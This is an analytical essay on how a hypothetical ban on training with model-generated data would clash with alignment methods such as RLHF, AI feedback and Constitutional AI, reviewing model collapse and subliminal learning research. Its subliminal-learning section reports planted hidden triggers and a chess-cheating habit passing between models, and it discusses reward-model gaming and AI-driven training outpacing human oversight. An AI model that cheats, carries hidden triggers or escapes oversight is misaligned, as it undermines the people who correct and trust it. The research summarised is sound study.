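# How a statutory ban on synthetic training data would collide with alignment techniques

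## How models are trained and what a ban would forbid

Synthetic data is data produced by a computer process rather than recorded from people or the world. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely heavily on one kind of it, model-generated data, which is text, labels, scores or probabilities produced by an AI model. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend, which includes refusing harmful requests, and much of it depends on model-generated data. A law against training on this data could therefore block safety methods as well as the practices its sponsors meant to stop. The extent would depend on how the law is worded and where in training developers use model output.

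### One question, four kinds of training

Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" This is an ordinary household question, but someone could also use the answer to hurt a neighbour, so it is a useful example to follow through training.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, the weights, are random, feeds it trillions of tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word), and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The text includes a poison-control leaflet and a few forum threads about bleach and ammonia, all written by people. The developer may also have had another model rewrite the leaflet as a quiz or a dialogue, and that version is model-generated. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Anthropic, the developer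 of Claude, compares it in a public notice on training to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature". Given the cleaning question, a base model might answer it, or might add five more questions as if continuing a quiz.

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. A person can write the reply about bleach, but a model can write it faster. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes its models with the data and code behind them. Its paper *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an earlier collection of 9.5 million conversations, covering safety as well as mathematics, code and chat, with answers mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

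In reinforcement learning the model writes the replies itself, and developers call each attempt a rollout. For the cleaning question it might produce four: a correct list, a list that leaves out acids, a flat refusal, and a correct list that ends in a recipe. Each reply gets a score, and training shifts the weights towards the replies that scored well. The scores may come from people, from a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or, in mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result. Even when people rate every reply, the developer is training on text that no person wrote.

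Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher answers the cleaning question and the student learns to imitate the answer. This is supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author. In another form, the student produces its own rollouts and the teacher corrects them token by token. After "never mix bleach with", for example, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each possible next word, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer. NVIDIA used this second form in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) to combine more than ten specialised teachers into a single model. People may have written the prompts and some of the teachers' training data, but models produced the rollouts and the corrections.

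Alignment training applies general techniques, namely fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, to a model's conduct. A pretrained model already knows the chemistry a householder might ask about. Alignment training teaches it to answer the householder directly and to refuse someone who wants to use the same knowledge against a neighbour, without treating the first person like the second. Anthropic's notice lists prepared examples, ratings from people, and training on written principles. For the last of these it uses Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises, revises and compares answers according to those principles. Some alignment work has also moved into pretraining. NVIDIA's pretraining data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with worked reasoning written by a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even a ban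 confined to pretraining would therefore affect some alignment work.

### The sample ban

No legislator drafted the following clause. It is an invention for this analysis, and a deliberately blunt one:

> No person shall train an AI model on data generated, in whole or in part, by an AI model.

Violating the clause requires an act, an object and an origin. The act is training. Running a model, testing it, or blocking its answers with a filter doesn't change any weights, so these remain lawful. But a developer who builds the filter by training a second model violates the clause if the training examples came from a model.

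The ban's scope depends largely on how broadly a court reads the word "data." If it means only documents, the ban would not cover a judgment such as "reply B is better than reply A," and a model could still grade answers that people wrote. If it means anything that affects how a model's weights are updated, the ban would also cover a teacher model's probabilities and a reward model's scores.

Origin is the least clear of the three, because of the words "in part". They cover a leaflet that a model reworded and, on a strict reading, a human essay in which a model corrected one sentence. *K2-Horizon* describes a borderline case. The team appended short questions to web pages, such as how many times the letter g occurs in the text, and computed the answers with a program. Answers like the letter count are synthetic data, but no AI model generated them, so the clause does not cover them. For questions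 about a page's most frequent verbs, or the people it names, the program relied on spaCy, a software library whose tagger is a small trained model. It is unclear whether an AI model generated those answers "in part".

The clause applies regardless of purpose, quality or ownership. A developer that trains on its own model's refusals commits the same offence as a rival that trains on them without permission. A court that read the clause literally would also have to treat ordinary reinforcement learning of language models as forbidden, because a model generates the rollouts, no matter who or what scores them.

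### What legislatures have actually proposed

A search of bill trackers and news up to early December 2026 found no enacted or pending law that forbids training on synthetic or model-generated data as such. The search may have missed an obscure state bill, and the trackers are incomplete. The law firm Steptoe, for example, describes its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) as a selection.

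The closest bill in subject matter is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, now before the U.S. Congress, whose stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed-source American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would mandate assessments of such extraction, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. In August the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty announced a Senate bill against the same conduct in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). The sponsors of both bills are targeting foreign companies that copy American ones, not American developers distilling their own models.

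Other bills start from what a model can do. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill was gaining support among Democrats by November. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention synthetic data, and the pause would stop training on it only by stopping training altogether. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides announced in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is closer in spirit to a ban on synthetic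 data. In the announcement, Whitesides warned of the consequences when people "let machines train machines", but his bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems are developing their successors, not forbid it.

Many bills address training data, and they mostly protect the people whose words are used. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer used their works, according to Steptoe's summary. The CLEAR Act would make developers file a notice of every registered work in a training set, with a penalty of $5,000 per missed notice, capped at $2.5 million, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works*. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal goes further and would let individuals sue over any use of their personal data or copyrightable work without express prior consent, according to the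 National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025).

Among privacy proposals, the People-First Chatbot Act would bar chatbot providers from training on minors' chat logs, and on adults' logs without consent. Lawmakers in Washington state want to stop employers from selling workers' emails and messages as training data. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that they were responding partly to the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, which sold its employee records and millions of emails to Google for $10 million.

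Each of these measures would make human data more expensive or legally riskier, so developers would presumably turn to model-generated data, the obvious substitute. The finite supply of human text is another reason to use generated data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained a small model with only 0.4 billion tokens of human-written text available. Repeating that text until it stopped helping gave an average of 43.6% on nine language tests, against 48.4% for the same model with all the fresh text it could use. Generated text is meant to close that gap. *K2-Horizon* used it for a different reason, to supply material that the web hardly contains, such as explicit step-by-step reasoning.

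Privacy laws can also restrict the synthetic data that developers use in place of real data. California's A.B. 2027, which died in committee on 14 May 2026, would have restricted the use of workers' data to replicate or replace their jobs. Research Live's *California law to restrict use of research data for AI falls* reports a market research trade body's objection that the bill would presumably have covered making synthetic research subjects out of real ones. A developer facing both limits like these and the sample ban would lose synthetic data just as real data became scarcer.

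### How much model-generated data developers use now

The best figures on synthetic data come from developers who publish how they train their models. Four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion of the tokens the team trained on are synthetic. Two models from other companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, generated much of the synthetic data. They produced 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions to mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS then rewrote the Qwen solutions as study guides (another 566 billion) and as dialogues (1.5 trillion). GPT-OSS also wrote 259 million programming exercises. The team left most of the synthetic material unchecked, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps.

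Other developers also use synthetic data heavily. For Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them web text that a model had rephrased. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) puts the full mix from which the developers drew training data at 20 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA does not give an overall synthetic share, but its largest category of pretraining data combines filtered web pages with synthetic ones. NVIDIA also reports that adding generated question-and-answer data to a late stage of training raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9. The questions were seeded from the training portions of public test sets, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of exam.

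Some developers get model-generated data from others instead of generating it themselves. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collections, which mix human and synthetic text. Under the sample ban, such a developer would need to know the history of files made by someone else.

The synthetic share of the training data is unknown for the most widely used systems. Since 1 January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data, but the summaries give little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has one sentence on the subject: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions data sets made with "synthetic distilled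 data", and *How was your training data acquired*, from the company behind the writing tool QuillBot, acknowledges that the company uses both its own models and other companies'. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical document released with them, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its sources, again without an amount. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with the disclosure laws "broad and vague at best". xAI, the developer of Grok, is fighting the California law in court, arguing that even this much disclosure would give away trade secrets.

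## Why a legislature might want a ban

Nobody has had to defend the sample ban before a legislative committee, so the case for it has to come from worries that researchers and politicians already have about model-generated data: that models degrade when they learn from each other's output, that they pick up hidden traits from one another, that developers can use them to disguise text taken from other people, and that humans will lose control of machines that train other machines. Each worry would justify banning some model-generated data, but it is much less clear that any of them justifies banning all of it.

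### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train successive generations of models on earlier models' output. A legislature might want a ban if it believes that such output is filling the web, where developers collect much of their text. If so, each new model will learn from a poorer record of human writing than the last, unless someone keeps the machine-written text out of training. No single developer can clean up the web, so it is reasonable to want a law.

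The loss is easiest to see in a model that consists of only two numbers. Take a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, draw $M$ samples from it, and fit a new bell curve to the samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. Then draw $M$ samples from the new curve, fit a third, and so on. The fitted mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it:

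$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Because $\bar{x}$ comes from the samples themselves, it lies closer to them than the true mean does. The exact relation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\mu)^2 - M(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

On average, the first term on the right equals $M\sigma^2$. The second equals $\sigma^2$, since an average of $M$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/M$. That leaves $(M-1)\sigma^2$, and dividing by $M$ gives

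$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

Every generation multiplies the expected variance by this factor. With $M = 100$, an average of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original variance remains after a hundred generations. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

Statisticians know this bias and usually correct it by dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$. The correction keeps the variance constant on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that it still shrinks to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and a long product of such factors shrinks toward zero in almost every run. Similarly, a gambler whose stake rises or falls by half on each coin toss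 has only 75% of the money left after one win and one loss.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of generations before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples in each. With a million samples instead of a hundred, a hundred generations of maximum-likelihood fitting leave 99.99% of the expected variance. The paper also has a result for words, which is closer to language. A word that occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text survives $k$ generations with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word with 1,000 occurrences is practically certain to survive a hundred generations, but for a word with ten, the guaranteed probability is only about 10%. Rare words therefore disappear first, and presumably rare facts and minority dialects do too.

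Shumailov and colleagues also tested the process on a real language model, and their paper in *Nature* made the idea famous. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Performance fell, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text back in at each generation, performance fell only slightly. The press mostly ignored this second result, and the *Wall Street Journal* likened training on model output to inbreeding.

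### Keeping the human data

The first experiment throws away all human text after one round, which no developer does. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this replacing of data with accumulating it, where each generation's output joins the human data and everything generated since. For linear regression they could calculate both cases exactly. If $C$ is the error of the first model, which saw only real data, the $n$th model has an error of

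$$C \times n \quad \text{(replacing)} \qquad\qquad C \times \left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) \quad \text{(accumulating)}$$

After a hundred generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. However long accumulation goes on, its multiplier never passes $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, because the $n$th batch makes up only $1/n$ of the data. That scales the batch's noise by $1/n$ and its contribution to the squared error by $1/n^2$.

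In the team's experiments with small language models, test error likewise rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. The "real" data in these experiments was itself model-generated, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. With pictures of faces, however, error rose slowly even under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

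*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It also studies regression, and finds that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can stop yielding better models as it grows. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean error that stops falling. The error may also level off at a very low value. When data is plentiful, the extra error in their formula is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so 1% synthetic data causes a ten-thousandth of the extra error that a fully synthetic set would.

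The paper's definition of synthetic data should interest a legislator even more, because it covers any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, whoever produced it. The harm in the theorem would therefore also come from badly chosen human text, but not from model output that matched the real distribution.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They expect no catastrophic decline as long as real data is retained and data sets keep growing in size and quality. They do expect models to lose some of the rare material, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this assessment is not neutral, and others are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that a small synthetic share can cause collapse and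 calls recovery nearly impossible. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the more modest claim that accumulation can avoid collapse but still produce a worse model than real data alone would.

Whether synthetic data helps or hurts seems to depend on how developers make it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When a third of the data was web text that a model had rephrased, training reached a given level of error five to ten times faster at the larger data sizes. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and "textbooks" that a model had written from scratch were clearly worse on their own. The study covers a single generation of models, so it can't show what effects build up over many generations.

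The French company PleIAs and its academic partners went further in *It's All Training* (2026) and trained models only on synthetic text. They used almost 80 billion tokens, most of them generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Their 600-million-parameter model beat two models of the same design, trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents from the web, by 11 to 17 points. A fifth of the generated questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, to teach the model not to answer everything with confidence. The models lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. This is also a loss of rare material, but it comes from the narrow choice of articles rather than from repeated copying.

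Checking synthetic data also helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified selection of synthetic data worked much better than training on the whole unverified set, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written set.

The surviving part of the argument concerns the open web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. Most of these pages are unlabeled. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels to check it against, but none of these conditions holds for a developer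 who scrapes the web.

If the concern is collapse, a ban should target unlabelled model output that developers scrape in bulk and use in place of human text. The sample ban would be hardest to apply to this material, because developers often can't tell which pages a model wrote. It would be easiest to apply to data they generate on purpose, even though they can check the quality of that data and keep the human originals alongside it. A duty to preserve human text, or to publish tests of how well a model handles rare dialects and subjects, would address the harm more directly. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before model output became widespread online.

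### Traits that travel in unrelated data

A model with a bad habit may pass it to the next model through training data about something else entirely, even if reviewers find nothing wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. This effect gives a legislature a reason to regulate where training data comes from, because checking the data's content isn't enough.

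Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of them. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, a hundred times each. In one series with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

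Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for a single step of training that makes this less mysterious. Let teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small step $\Delta_T$ that makes it, say, fonder of owls. Its output on any other input, including a list of numbers, then shifts by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly that output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small step to bring its own output on the list closer to the teacher's. For a squared-error loss and a step size $\eta$, that step is

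$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about. To a first approximation, training on the numbers can't make the student less fond of owls, and will usually make it fonder. The proof assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and then the product can have either sign. The proof also covers only the direction of one small step and doesn't show how far the student moves.

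Experiments support the claim about starting points. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait behaves like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, that the student learns this push, and that part of it is meaningful only within that family of models. Traits that the researchers couldn't bring out by applying the push directly, such as a fondness for raccoons or frogs, didn't pass to students either.

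The effect is inconsistent, which bears on how much a legislator should worry about it. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers did so in 13% of them after the researchers removed the standard opening instruction. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found almost none in one of the three models it tested. However, Cloud and colleagues got reliable results through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

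Researchers have also shown that more traits can transfer, including more troubling ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another test, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game passed the habit on through numbers alone. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Some transfers needed more than text. A student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but only the answer format when it trained on the words the teacher chose. These students all used LoRA as well, so the results don't resolve the question Nief and colleagues raised. Researchers also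 planted the trait on purpose in all this work, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases that arise by themselves may transfer differently.

Subliminal learning is still the best argument for a rule about origin, because the harm comes from the data's origin and inspecting the data doesn't reveal it. But origin matters in this way only when the data comes from a model with a bad trait and the student descends from the same base. A network pretrained from random weights doesn't share a base with the models that wrote its data, and nobody has shown the effect for the trillions of synthetic tokens in a collection like that of *K2-Horizon*. Teacher and student can share a base in fine-tuning, so a ban drawn tightly around subliminal learning might cover Constitutional AI, where they are the same model, while allowing most synthetic pretraining data. A milder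 rule could require developers to record which model wrote each data set and to test that model for bad behaviour first. Supporters of a ban would object that this rule misses whatever the tests miss.

### Laundering text through a generator

A simpler argument is that synthetic data lets developers get round copyright. Suppose the law forbids a developer to train on a novelist's books without a licence, but another company has already trained a model on them. The developer can generate a million pages of fiction with that model, train on those, and truthfully say that its data set contains nothing by the novelist. The same method works with medical records or private letters. According to this argument, the law has to cover a generator's output as well as the originals, because otherwise anyone with access to a generator can get round it.

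The danger is real but limited. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models have leaked passages of their training data word for word, which can put private or copyrighted material into a synthetic data set. Copyright is less clearly at issue when a model rephrases a text, because it generally protects the author's wording but not the facts. Rephrasing is also the more common case, as in the synthetic data for Trinity Large.

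For this purpose a legislature would need to ban output that reproduces protected text or identifies people, and perhaps all output from generators whose makers obtained their data unlawfully. It has no need to ban a model's refusal to help someone gas a neighbour, which launders nobody's novel. A total ban could even work against privacy. The same survey points out that carefully made synthetic data can stand in for sensitive records, and a hospital that couldn't train a model on invented patients would have to use real ones or do without. (Copying a rival company's model is a separate complaint, and existing laws and contracts deal with it in their own terms.)

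### Machines training machines

The last argument is that a ban would keep development from running far ahead of human oversight. People can examine and correct a new model only so fast. As long as people also have to write its training data and grade its answers, development is limited to a similar pace. Model-generated data removes that limit, because each model can write the training data for its successor and grade its answers. Capability may then grow faster than anyone's ability to check it. Whitesides has voiced a similar worry.

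Anyone who accepts this will see the benefits of synthetic data as reasons for a ban. The speed-up of five to ten times that Kang and colleagues report indicates how much a ban could slow developers down. Without rephrased text, developers would have to buy more computing power, find more human writing or settle for weaker models, and a supporter may welcome all three. If nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than today's, extra years are worth a great deal, even if they mean giving up some useful products. The supporter can also accept that a ban would damage alignment methods, and argue that a weaker model needs less aligning.

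That last step is the easiest part of the argument to challenge, because a ban might not reduce capability and control equally. A base model would still learn chemistry from human text, but the training that teaches it whom to help relies much more on generated answers. If the ban reduced control more than capability, models would be somewhat less able and considerably harder to trust. Nobody has measured the two effects, which depend on how much of the synthetic data in each method human data could replace.

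How far the loop runs on its own is also uncertain. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models which criticise and rewrite their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that faulty reflection can entrench a wrong belief. This offers little reassurance where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, because the loop there doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

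A legislature that wanted to stop the loop would aim at this checked output, together with the rollouts that raise general ability. The sample ban would still leave much of the loop untouched. For example, a model that writes the training code or designs the next experiment speeds up its successor without contributing any training data. The worry about runaway progress is also in some tension with the argument from collapse. If training on model output ruins models, the loop slows down by itself, and if it makes them dangerously capable, collapse isn't much of a threat. A sponsor can hold both views only by applying the collapse argument to carelessly scraped data and the runaway argument to carefully generated, verified data, but the sample ban treats both kinds of data alike.

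## Human feedback, AI feedback and Constitutional AI under a ban

The sample ban forbids reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the model writes the answers used in training. People compare those answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. The ban equally forbids methods in which a second model does the comparing. Developers would have to rely on what people can write themselves, and how much alignment training survives depends on how well that writing can replace the model's own attempts.

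### Human judges, model-written answers

RLHF usually starts from a model that the developer has already fine-tuned on good replies, which people may have written. That model answers each prompt twice, and a person marks the better answer. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. A developer who trains a reward model this way has already violated the sample ban, because a model wrote both answers and the person only chose between them.

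Next comes the reinforcement learning itself. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer wants to raise $J$, the average score of the answers the model gives, which is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it equals

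$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ matters for the ban because it means that the average runs over answers sampled from the model. Developers can't add up every possible answer, so they sample a few, multiply each one's score by the direction that would make it more likely, and average the results. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this rule with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Without the penalty, a model can drift into odd text that the reward model scores highly.

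If people scored the four rollouts for the question about cleaning products directly, they might give 1.0 to the correct list, 0.4 to the list that leaves out acids, 0.2 to the flat refusal and 0 to the list that ends in a recipe. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score (here 0.4), to make the estimate less noisy. Training then makes the correct list more likely (+0.6), leaves the incomplete list alone (0), and makes the refusal (−0.2) and the recipe (−0.4) less likely.

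To keep the average correct when this formula uses human-written answers, each answer needs the weight $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/h(y\mid x)$, where $h$ is the human distribution it comes from. Nobody knows $h$, and the weights would be useless even if $h$ were known. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer half the probability that a human writer would, the weight is $2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-60}$. Dropping the weights and giving every human answer a score of 1 leaves $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The sample ban allows this, but it only teaches the model to imitate good answers, without showing it which of its own tendencies are bad.

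The ban's effect does not depend on who or what does the scoring, so it would also stop reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, treats as an extension of RLHF. That training is behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, so the ban would harm more than alignment.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

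Constitutional AI uses model output more than RLHF does, because a model also does much of the judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so the method depended on rollouts from that earlier training.

One of their prompts is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model complies and recommends an app. The researchers then give it a written instruction to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it generates a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be a crime. They next instruct it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises strongly against the idea and mentions legal trouble. The researchers repeat the critique and revision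 four times, each time with an instruction drawn at random from 16 principles. They pair the prompt with the revised answers, discard the critiques and the original reply, and fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the pairs.

The fine-tuned model then writes two new answers to the wifi prompt. Suppose one refuses curtly and the other explains the refusal and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A separate model receives both answers, along with a principle such as "choose the less harmful reply", and picks (A) or (B). The researchers use the probabilities it gives to the two letters, perhaps 0.2 and 0.8, as the label. They train a reward model on these labels, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answers the wifi prompt repeatedly and the reward model scores each attempt.

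Model output enters at every step except the writing of prompts for helpful replies:

| Step | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts for helpful replies | 135,296 | none |
| Critiques and revisions | 16 principles | about 731,000 of each |
| Helpful replies for fine-tuning | none | two per prompt |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 135,296, on helpfulness | 182,831, on harmlessness |
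| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |
| Rollouts and their scores | none | all |

Only about 14% of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage came from people. Even the column for people overstates what a developer could keep under the ban. In the 135,296 human comparisons, people chose between two answers that a model wrote. The 42,496 human-written prompts are partial conversations in which crowdworkers tried to bait a model, so many of them presumably contain its earlier replies. The developer could keep the principles and any prompts for helpful replies that contain no model text.

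In tests with crowdworkers, the finished model was more harmless than models trained on human feedback, at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections to sensitive questions, which the earlier human-feedback model had often met with a stock refusal. Part of this advantage comes from how Bai and colleagues set up the comparison. They told the crowdworkers to prefer open answers to evasive ones when both were harmless, but the earlier model was trained on labels from workers who had simply picked the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the test instruction might have closed some of the gap.

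The method had faults. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions still tended to improve the answers, and larger models did almost as well without critiques. A model trained for too long told people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people have never properly observed. A sponsor of the ban could cite this warning in its favor.

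### AI labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues combined AI feedback with other changes, so their results don't show how a model's judgments compare with people's. Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested this directly by training small PaLM 2 models with RLHF and with RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, one reward model learned from existing human labels and another from the labels of a much larger PaLM 2 model. The rest of the training was much the same, and human raters judged the trained models' answers.

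| Result | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and raters who compared the two kinds of model directly had no clear preference. AI feedback did better only on harmlessness. Both methods produced longer summaries than the starting model, which may have raised their scores. Correcting for length lowers the 73% and 71% to 61% and 59%.

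Reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences better than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries, yet the final models were no better. The gain also doesn't depend on a judge more capable than the model being trained. For helpful replies, Lee and colleagues also had a model score the rollouts directly, starting training from an exact copy of it, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

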